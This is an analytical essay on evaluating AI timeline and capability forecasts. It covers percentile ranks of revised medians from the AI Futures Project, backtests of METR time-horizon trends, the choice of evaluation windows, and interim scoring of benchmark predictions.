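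Revisions to forecast dates are harder to test than revisions to probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that no series of changing expectations is suspicious by itself, because any series could be normal if the possible outcomes range widely enough. On average, the squared changes in a mean should add up to the reduction in variance, so a checker needs the spread of each earlier forecast as well as its central date.

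### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The project has published enough spreads to rank several of its later medians. AI 2027 gives Lifland's April 2025 forecast of a superhuman coder, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives his December forecast of the slightly easier automated coder. His median moved to mid-2030 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and to January 2030 in the August update. The ranks below are interpolated on the logarithm of the time remaining.

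| Old forecast | Old median and 80% interval | Later median | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | mid-2032, in December 2025 | about 42 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | mid-2032 (mid-2027 to 2085) | mid-2030, in April 2026 | 60 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | mid-2032 (mid-2027 to 2085) | January 2030, in August 2026 | 63 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | 2027 or sooner, in November 2026 | 75 or higher |
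| Time-horizon model, Lifland's settings, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | about 2032, in December 2025 | about 25 |

The first three moves are small. A rank of 63 is about a third of a standard deviation from the centre, which is roughly a typical move if the news removed 10% of the variance. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about 1.5 years earlier in April 2026, which gives a rank of about 59 in his December forecast.

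The model's forecast moved much more. If the news between April and December 2025 removed 10% of the variance, a rank of 25 is a two-standard-deviation surprise. But most of the change had little to do with news. With median settings, the new model's date was five years later than the old one's, and the AI Futures Project attributes only 0.6 of those years to time horizons having grown more slowly than it had assumed. About two years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before the milestone, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need.

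The old model's interval allowed for uncertainty about its settings but not for the chance that the model itself was wrong. Lifland's personal forecast did allow for that chance. It had a later median and a much longer tail, and it needed only a modest revision. When forecasters publish both a model's output and their own view, a checker should treat them as separate forecasts.

The most dramatic revision came in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If an automated coder comes no later than that, Lifland's median for it must also have moved to 2027 or sooner, which is at least the 75th rank of the forecast he had made less than three months before. A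 move that large would be typical only if the news removed about 45% of the variance.

November's revision may have been too big. Its immediate cause was the AI speed-up implied by METR's estimate, which was above the 96th percentile in the group's August distributions. News that surprising should move a median a long way, but the estimate was also very uncertain. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Whether the revision was too big depends on how strong METR's estimate was as evidence, which the percentile ranks don't measure.

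Long runs of revisions in the same direction can mean that a forecaster is absorbing the same news too slowly. According to the AI Futures Project's list, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, from about 2070 to 2027, then later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and earlier again in April 2026. The direction changed only twice in nine revisions. If each direction were a coin toss, two or fewer changes would happen about 14% of the time. This is weak evidence of slow updating, and the team reconstructed the earliest medians from single probabilities.

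The definitions also changed between forecasts. Kokotajlo's 2030 date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", and his 2027 date from November 2023 was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The AI Futures Project changed its headline milestone from superhuman coder to automated coder to superhuman AI researcher. In August 2026, it also began to condition its forecasts on development going as fast as is technically feasible. That condition alone would move the median earlier for anyone who had previously allowed for a government slowdown, so the rank of 63 may overstate how much Lifland changed his mind.

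### A longer record, and crowds

Lifland's older forecasts show a much larger revision. In 2021 his views were close to a published forecast that gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. By April 2025 his median for AGI was 2031, and roughly 90% or more of the 2021 forecast's probability fell after that date. Even if four years of news removed a third of the variance, this is a shift of more than two standard deviations.

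The probability by 2036 gives a simpler check. Lifland's rose from a little over 10% in 2021 to about 20% in July 2022 and above 50% by December 2024. A rational forecaster's later probability should, on average, equal the current one. If a 10% forecast rises to 50% or more with probability q, the average later probability is at least 0.5q, so q can be at most 20%. Lifland started slightly above 10%, so a rise like his should happen to a rational forecaster at most a little over one time in five. He says he had discounted short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety are biased towards them. The rise suggests that he discounted them too much or was unlucky, but it is far from proof of either. The comparison is also inexact because transformative AI and AGI are different milestones.

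A crowd's median forecast can change even if no one changes their mind. Metaculus's AGI forecasts combine the predictions of whoever is currently participating, so new users can move the median by themselves. A checker who has the individual predictions should compare only the people who made both the earlier and the revised forecast. The checker should also read each question's resolution terms, since "weakly general" AI is an easier target than full AGI.

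LEAP asks a more stable panel and publishes pooled spreads, so its repeated AGI question suits this check better. The check ranks the new pooled median within the old pooled spread, as it would rank an outcome. About half of that spread's variance comes from disagreement between panelists, so news that removed 10% of each panelist's own variance but left their disagreements unchanged would remove only about 5% of the pool's. The new median should then fall between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of the old spread in 95% of years, and a shift of several years in the headline date may easily fit inside that range.

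### Why agreement with a newer forecast proves little

A forecaster who publishes the same distribution every year gets a rank of 50 every time, however wrong the forecast is. A new median close to the old one shows that the forecaster is consistent, but both forecasts can contain the same error.

The support that a revised forecast gives an earlier one can disappear quickly, as it did with Lifland's superhuman coder forecasts. In December 2025 he wrote that his April median of 2030 now looked "more right" than the model's December 2028, and that he was glad he had added time for unknown errors. He repeated the point in August 2026. By November he and his colleagues expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which made the model's date look better. None of these milestones had arrived by then, so Lifland had been judging one forecast by another the whole time.

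Agreement between methods has a similar weakness. In August the AI Futures Project estimated when an automated coder would arrive using three methods, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. The dates were similar, which the project found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the settings for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from a simplified version of the programmer-speedup method before choosing his settings for it.

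The same caution applies to Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and projected when developers could afford it. Her median was in the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the original conclusion twenty years too late. That verdict is based on comparing Cotra's date with today's forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s and could also be wrong.

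Her inputs, however, can now be checked against real data. In 2025 John Crox compared them with measurements from Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, but she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year. The measured figure was 3.0 times. She had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed halved every 16 months, and had then assumed slower progress for AGI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

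According to Epoch AI's figures, the computation used for training grows 3.6-fold a year. If algorithms also improve 3.0-fold a year, effective computation grows nearly 11-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold if they improve only 1.3-fold. A target that takes 20 years to reach at the faster rate takes about 31 at the slower one. The wrong figure for algorithms could therefore have made Cotra's date roughly a decade later, if today's forecasters are right that it was too late.

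## Backtesting trend extrapolations

When no one recorded a forecast, forecasters can use a backtest to reconstruct what extending a trend would have predicted. They hide all data after some past date, extend the trend in the remaining data, and rank the later result within the range of predictions this produces. Backtests are attractive for AI because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes, the field has few resolved forecasts to check. A high rank shows that a forecast made by extending the trend would have been too late, but it doesn't show what people actually expected at the time.

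### The steps

1. Choose a cut date and a target date, for example one year apart.
2. Collect only the figures that were public at the cut.
3. Fit the trend to them.
4. Work out a spread that allows for error in the fitted line as well as scatter around it.
5. Rank the outcome within the spread.
6. Move the cut forward and repeat.

Many AI trends are roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, so that one unit is one doubling, and let x be the release date. If n models came out before the cut, the forecast for a date x₀ is centred on the fitted line and has variance

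s² × [1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where s is the typical distance of a model from the line and x̄ is the average release date. The 1 is the new model's own scatter, 1/n is the uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term is the uncertainty in its slope, which grows as the target moves away from the data. With few models, s is itself uncertain, so the spread should follow Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than a bell curve.

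Statisticians call the repeated version rolling-origin evaluation. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) explains that the checker has to choose how far ahead to forecast, how far to move the cut each time, and whether the fitting window grows or keeps a fixed length. A fixed window drops the oldest points, so it adapts sooner when the trend changes, but it has less data than a growing window, which keeps every point.

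### METR's series as a worked example

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled every 207 days since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later. The trend predicts

60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes,

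and METR measured 320. The outcome was log₂(320/150), or about 1.1 doublings, above the forecast. If the forecast's standard deviation is one doubling, the rank is 86. If it is half a doubling, the rank is 99.

Half a doubling is probably too narrow a spread. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which implies a standard deviation of 0.54 doublings from measurement error alone. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure is 0.44. Uncertainty in the doubling time, which has a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, adds only about 0.13 doublings over nine months, though it would add 0.5 over three years. If these three errors are independent, they combine to 0.7 doublings and the rank is 94. Kwa and colleagues say that measurement errors are highly correlated between models, since unusually easy tasks raise every model's horizon. That correlation would narrow the spread, but real differences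 between models released around the same time would widen it.

The calculation also starts from a single model, so it assumes that any lead Claude 3.7 Sonnet had over the trend would last. Fitting a line to several models avoids this. For example, a line can be fitted to five of the leading models released by the cut, using their horizons on METR's original tasks: GPT-2 (2 seconds), two versions of GPT-4 (5.4 and 8.5 minutes), GPT-4o (9.2 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes). The fitted horizon doubles every 215 days, with s equal to 0.59 doublings. It is about 40 minutes at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release date and 98 minutes at Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.5 measured 289 minutes on the original tasks, 1.56 doublings above the prediction.

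The bracketed term in the variance formula is 1 + 0.20 + 0.34 = 1.54, so the standard deviation is 0.59 × √1.54, or 0.73 doublings. With three degrees of freedom, the outcome's percentile rank is 94, which makes it a one-in-16 surprise. Using a normal distribution and counting only the scatter around the line would give a rank of 99.6, or a surprise of about one in 260. A full backtest would use every leading model released by the cutoff, but it would still have few data points.

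### The figures available at the time

The values of 60 and 320 minutes come from METR's January 2026 table, and METR corrected its recent estimates in March. A true backtest has to use the figures published at the time. On the original tasks, the two values were 56 and 289 minutes. With those values, the outcome is 1.05 doublings above the forecast, with ranks of 85 and 98 for the two spreads. The change is small because both values moved in the same direction. Using the old starting value of 56 with the new final value of 320 would increase the miss to 1.2 doublings.

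The estimates for other models changed more. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR's January table lists 94 minutes on the original tasks and 121 on the new ones. When METR first evaluated Claude Opus 4, a forum user reported a horizon of 80 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*. The January table lists 86 minutes on the original tasks and 101 on the new ones.

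The intervals changed too. The original interval for Opus 4.5 extended past 20 hours and implied a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings. But according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit and would have been surprised by a true horizon above 20 hours.

Even the 207-day doubling time is based partly on o3, which came out in April 2025, after the cut. Because o3 was well above the long-run trend, leaving it out would lengthen the doubling time, lower the forecast and raise the outcome's rank.

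### Why successive cuts are not separate tests

Moving the cutoff date forward produces more ranks, but many of them depend on the same outcome. The table starts from three models that each set a record on the original tasks and extrapolates from each at the 207-day rate to 24 November 2025, when Opus 4.5 was released. All ranks assume a standard deviation of one doubling. The last column replaces the Opus 4.5 outcome with the 173 minutes measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had released five days earlier.

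| Starting model | Its horizon | Forecast | Rank of 289 minutes | Rank of 173 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February | 56 minutes | 140 minutes | 85 | 62 |
| o3, April | 94 minutes | 198 minutes | 71 | 42 |
| GPT-5, August | 138 minutes | 199 minutes | 71 | 42 |

All three forecasts look late when Opus 4.5 is the outcome, but two of them look slightly early when it is left out. The three late results depend on the same model, so they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. The last column also shows why the target date should come from the calendar rather than from a model's release. A backtest that ends on the day a record-breaking model comes out will usually find that the trend was too slow.

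Overlapping forecast periods cause the same problem even when a different model sets each record. Suppose progress consists of independent monthly surprises, and the checker makes one-year forecasts every three months. Neighbouring forecasts share nine months of surprises, so their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation falls to 0.5 for forecasts made six months apart, 0.25 at nine months and zero at a year. Twelve such forecasts have an effective sample size of about 3.4. In practice, even forecasts made a year apart aren't fully independent, because each fit reuses the earlier data.

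METR's series is too short for many separate tests. Only three of its leading models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, came out before 2023, and a line fitted to three points leaves a single degree of freedom, which makes the spread too wide to be useful. One-year forecasts from the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025 would give three outcomes that don't overlap.

### How published backtests turned out

The most thorough published backtest of benchmark forecasts is by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups of about equal size. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

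They compared six methods. Some predicted scores directly from the release date or the amount of training computation. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, either the main factor the benchmark scores share or an Elo rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points for the best models of each period.

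| Intermediate measure | Starting from release date | Starting from training computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Common factor | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and the study notes that it has little evidence about longer forecasts. The 9.5-point error is therefore a poor guide to the spread of a forecast a year ahead. The study also reports the size of the errors but not their direction, so it doesn't show whether the methods predicted progress too early or too late.

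In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and agents with a simple setup would score 54%. (Elsewhere in the paper the figures are 85% and 55%.) Claude Opus 4.5 held the record in January 2026 with 80.9%, according to the developers' own scores collected in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported a best score of 76.8% among many models run with the same simple setup.

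The paper's other forecasts for that month can be compared with the end-of-2025 results for the AI Digest survey.

| Forecast for January 2026 | Predicted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple setup | 54% | 76.8% |
| Cybench, best agents | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The first forecast was slightly early, and the other three were late. The authors had expected their forecasts to be late, because their method did not account for new models that reason at length before answering. The comparison is rough for the simple setup and for RE-Bench, because the outcomes came from different agents than the forecasts used, and better agents raise scores without any change in the underlying model. The RE-Bench forecast relied on agents that METR had made little effort to optimize. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*,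 upgrading the agent software, test environments and token limits in February 2026 improved its measured scores significantly.

The paper also forecast that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In mid-April, the record among publicly listed models was 87.6%, set by Claude Opus 4.7, while Steel's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Mythos at 93.9%. If an agent first passed 90% between March and August, the rank is between 50 and about 20, which is unremarkable. The paper expected the simple setup to reach 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records 97% for Claude Opus 5 with a simple agent by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months sooner. OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems, so it is hard to know how much of that 97% is skill.

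David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) used training computation to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. A backtest can therefore show good forecasts of an average score even when the forecasts for most individual tasks are poor.

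### Curves that agree about the past

The variance formula assumes that the trend is a straight line, which METR's data can't confirm. A steady exponential, two kinds of accelerating curve and a curve that levels off all fit the results through the end of 2025 about equally well, but they give very different dates for reaching a one-month horizon.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that levelling off is as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and found that it had passed its steepest point on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they acknowledge that they measured both errors on the same models used for fitting. The comparison also favours their curve because they fitted it to minimize errors in the horizon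 itself, while METR minimized errors in its logarithm.

Later models provide a rough out-of-sample check of the simple S-curve. This kind of curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point, which here is June 2025. METR's original values on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, so the ceiling must be a little over 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was measured at 289 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours three months later. The S-curve fitted the past far better than the exponential, but new models exceeded its ceiling almost immediately.

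Ge and colleagues also propose a model with separate S-curves for basic ability and for reasoning. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then level off. A backtest on results from before then can do little to distinguish the two models, however many cutoff dates it uses.

A checker can account for this doubt by combining the forecast distributions from several curves. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* sets out three paths for the series: doubling every 7 months, doubling every 3.5 months, and a gradual return from the fast rate to the slow one. Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025, the slow rate leads to about 20 hours at the end of 2026 and the fast rate to about 73. If each forecast has a standard deviation of one doubling, a result of 40 hours falls at the 85th percentile on the slow path and the 19th on the fast one. Weighting the two equally puts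 it at the 52nd. Kwa and colleagues' interval for when a one-month horizon will arrive, about two years wide, leaves out this doubt. They say that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the tasks represent real work.

### What the checker already knows

Someone running a backtest knows what happened even if they hide all the later data, and that knowledge can influence every choice they make in the backtest, a problem statisticians call hindsight leakage.

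Hindsight is hardest to remove from the choice of series. METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, so a backtest with a February 2025 cutoff extends a series that no outsider could have extended then. Kwa and colleagues tested the older models retrospectively, on tasks they put together after those models came out. We now pay attention to the series partly because it kept rising smoothly, and backtests rarely include the measures that people abandoned.

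Early in 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have extrapolated from SWE-bench Verified instead, where Kwa and colleagues' method showed the horizon doubling about every 70 days. At that rate, a horizon of 60 minutes in February would grow to 15 hours by late November. If the forecast had a standard deviation of one doubling, the measured 320 minutes would fall at its 7th percentile, and the forecast would look much too early instead of too late.

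Knowing when the trend changed can also affect the choice of cut. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Extending the trend from September 2024 slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They say they picked that date as a worst case because the first reasoning models were just appearing. This is a fair stress test, but its rank shouldn't be pooled with ranks from cuts chosen by the calendar.

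Their scale can let later data into a backtest in a less obvious way. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so adding results from 2025 can change the estimated ability of a model from 2023. A strict backtest would recompute the whole scale at each cutoff using only the data available by then, as Pimpale and colleagues did for their common factor.

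Trying several methods and reporting only the best also lets hindsight into a backtest, because the best result is partly luck. With six methods and few leading models, the lowest error in Pimpale and colleagues' table probably understates how far that method would miss on new data. To avoid this, the checker can use a fixed rule to choose the method at each cutoff date, taking the one that did best at earlier cutoffs and scoring only its next forecast. The checker can choose benchmarks by a similar rule, such as including every benchmark that had scores for at least five leading models at the cutoff, even if researchers later dropped it.

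No extrapolation rule can recover what a forecaster would have added to the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the end of 2026 with a median time horizon of 24 hours, although its author had calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20. A backtest of the trend would have tested the lower figure, not the author's forecast. A month after making the forecasts, the author already thought them much too conservative.

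## How the choice of evaluation window changes the verdict

The dates used to check recorded forecasts matter as much as the cut date of a backtest. A checker can vary when the forecasts were made, when the outcomes are read, and how far ahead the forecasts reach. Any two of these fix the third, since a three-year forecast from mid-2022 has to be read in mid-2025. Switching to newer forecasts while keeping the same reading date therefore means switching to shorter ones. If the newer forecasts do better, the forecasters may have improved, or the shorter forecasts may just have been easier. Demographers have the same trouble separating the effects of age, birth year and calendar year.

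### When the forecasts were made

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for its time horizon, calculated from three starting years on both its old and new tasks. Where METR gave 95% intervals, they are in brackets.

| Data since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
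| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the 197 days combine old values for those models with new values for the rest.)

A forecast of tenfold growth in a year implies a doubling every 110 days. That forecast would be too early compared with the trend on the new tasks since 2019 or 2023, but too late compared with the trend since 2024. Moving the start of the window from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the doubling time, while changing the tasks shortened it by about a fifth at most.

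A start date of 2024 could have been chosen in hindsight because growth looked fast afterwards. But METR's original report had already raised the possibility that progress sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) notes that only six data points supported this at the time. Models released after the original report are a fairer test of the speed-up, because nobody could have picked the start date to fit them.

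The starting point matters even more when growth is calculated from only two data points. The next table shows growth from each starting model to Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. The last column shows where 320 minutes falls in a forecast that starts from each model's horizon, doubles it every 131 days and has a standard deviation of one doubling.

| Starting model | Horizon | Doubling time, new tasks | Doubling time, old tasks | Rank of Opus 4.5 |
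|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 113 days | 115 days | 63 |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 minutes | 158 days | 137 days | 39 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 188 days | 102 days | 40 |

The same forecasting rule looks slightly late when the window starts in February and slightly early when it starts in April or August. None of these ranks is surprising, and the doubling time from August is very uncertain, because Opus 4.5 was only 0.58 doublings ahead of GPT-5 and each model's horizon has a standard error of about half a doubling. On the old tasks, the window starting in August with GPT-5 shows the fastest growth of the three instead of the slowest.

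Estimates of a speed-up depend on two windows, one for the recent rate and one for the baseline. METR compared October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. That finding prompted the AI Futures Project's large revision in November 2026. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 25% higher than the baseline, the speed-up would fall from 1.9-fold to about 1.5-fold.

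The end date also matters. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 alongside Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Outsiders can't easily try other end dates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

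### When the checker reads the outcome

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. Their central forecasts for 30 June 2022 are below, with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, contest problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
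| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Three of the four forecasts were too late, and the results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the 90% intervals. But the MATH record, from a Google model called Minerva, came out on 30 June, the day of the deadline. Before that, the record was about 7%, below the central forecast of 12.7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the MATH forecast would have looked too early, and the four forecasts would have split evenly between early and late.

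Records on a hard benchmark often rise in jumps like this, so the verdict on one question can depend on when a result is published. Steinhardt's design reduces the problem by asking for forecasts of the same benchmark at four dates, but a jump by one date still affects all the later ones.

The second year's results show how much a forecast's age matters when the target date stays the same. The 2021 forecasters expected 21% on MATH by June 2023. The result was 69.6%, so their forecast was far too late. Steinhardt's own forecast for the same date was slightly early, but he made it after seeing the jump from Minerva, with only a year left to forecast. Both the newer information and the shorter wait helped him, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

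Even a few months can make a large difference. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, around July, superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%. They raised their forecasts considerably by the final stage, around October. Steinhardt thought the first forecast was low because they had failed to predict Minerva, though he said some may have run out of time.

### How far ahead the forecasts looked

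A forecaster with the wrong growth rate misses by more as the forecast gets longer. Suppose time horizons double every 131 days, but a forecaster expects them to double every 197 days. The forecast's standard deviation combines 0.7 doublings of measurement error with 0.5 doublings per year for uncertainty about the growth rate. If progress follows the true trend exactly, the outcomes get these ranks.

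| Looking ahead | Shortfall, in doublings | Standard deviation, in doublings | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.23 | 0.71 | 63 |
| 1 year | 0.93 | 0.86 | 86 |
| 2 years | 1.87 | 1.22 | 94 |
| 3 years | 2.80 | 1.66 | 95 |

The forecaster makes the same mistake in every row, but detecting it would take dozens of independent questions with three-month forecasts and only a few with two-year forecasts. Reporting short and long forecasts separately keeps many easy short ones from hiding the error.

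Long-range forecasts are always old by the time they resolve. A three-year forecast that resolves in 2026 was made in 2023, so it may be weak evidence of how the same people forecast today.

### Judging a forecast before its deadline

Checkers often score a forecast while it still has months to run. For a record score, this can produce only one kind of verdict. If y is the record today and Y is the record at the deadline, then Y can't be lower than y, so

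F(y) ≤ F(Y).

The final rank therefore can't be lower than today's. If today's rank is already 80, the forecast will turn out to be too late, but if it is 20, the final rank could be anything from 20 to 100. An interim check can thus show that a forecast was too late, but not that it was too early.

As with date forecasts, a tally such as "three too late, none too early" can come from perfectly calibrated forecasters, because the other questions are still undecided. (The inequality fails if someone corrects a score downwards, as METR did in March 2026, and it doesn't apply to quantities that can fall, such as a company's market value.)

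An interim rank can still be informative when the forecast is for a best score, because a best score can't fall. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. In June 2022, four years early, Minerva's 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so the final rank would be at least that high.

A weaker case is Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of METR's time horizon at the end of 2026, which had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. After METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she already thought the forecast was too low, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). But 12 hours was only at about the 11th percentile of her forecast. The measurement's 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, runs from below the 1st percentile of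 her forecast to about the 95th.

Cotra made a new forecast after seeing that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, with ten months of progress still to come. She now guessed that the time horizon would be above 100 hours at the end of the year, roughly the 99th percentile of her January forecast. She may well be right, but the January forecast looked too late only in comparison with her new one, because the year-end outcome was not yet known.

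The forecast stays open until 31 December. She also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure such horizons. In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure", so the final rank may also have a wide range.

In January Cotra also gave five milestones about an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and another five about a 20% chance, which implies five successes by the end of the year. By 13 August two had clearly happened. An AI had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and several had solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A third milestone, making a simple visual novel, had probably happened, and a fourth, writing a publishable mathematics paper, was ambiguous.

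Cotra's forecasts implied about 3.7 successes by that date if each milestone had a constant daily chance of happening, or 3.0 if the successes were spread evenly over the rest of the year. The actual count of two to four is therefore about on schedule. But Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that milestones seemed to be arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, mostly because of mathematics. She added that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

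The LEAP panel's year-end forecasts have led to firmer verdicts. Experts surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025 gave median forecasts of 14% for the best score in 2026 and 33% for 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

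A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems and that four models had previously solved one each, three different problems in all. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those models combined. The 14% forecast amounts to about two problems, so the forecast was clearly too low, but it would be risky to infer much about coding in general from a difference of three problems.

Interim checks can identify forecasts that were too early by comparing them with a newer forecast instead of the current record. In August 2023, Steinhardt made this kind of comparison for the 2022 tournament's predictions for 2024. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the best MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, while the superforecasters' own prediction implied a 5% chance. This kind of check is only as good as the newer forecast, so it can't replace checking against the actual outcome.

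### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with the previous 18 months of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he concludes that superforecasters and the public were too late by the most, experts were also too late, and company leaders were slightly too early.

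| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | most forecasters | 3 hours | passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
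| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |

The outcomes in the first, second, third and fifth rows have already passed the forecasts, so those late verdicts won't change unless someone corrects the figures. In October, though, these four forecasts could only count as late or undecided, because the questions ran to the end of 2026. The mathematics claim still lacks formal validation, which Todd says could take several years.

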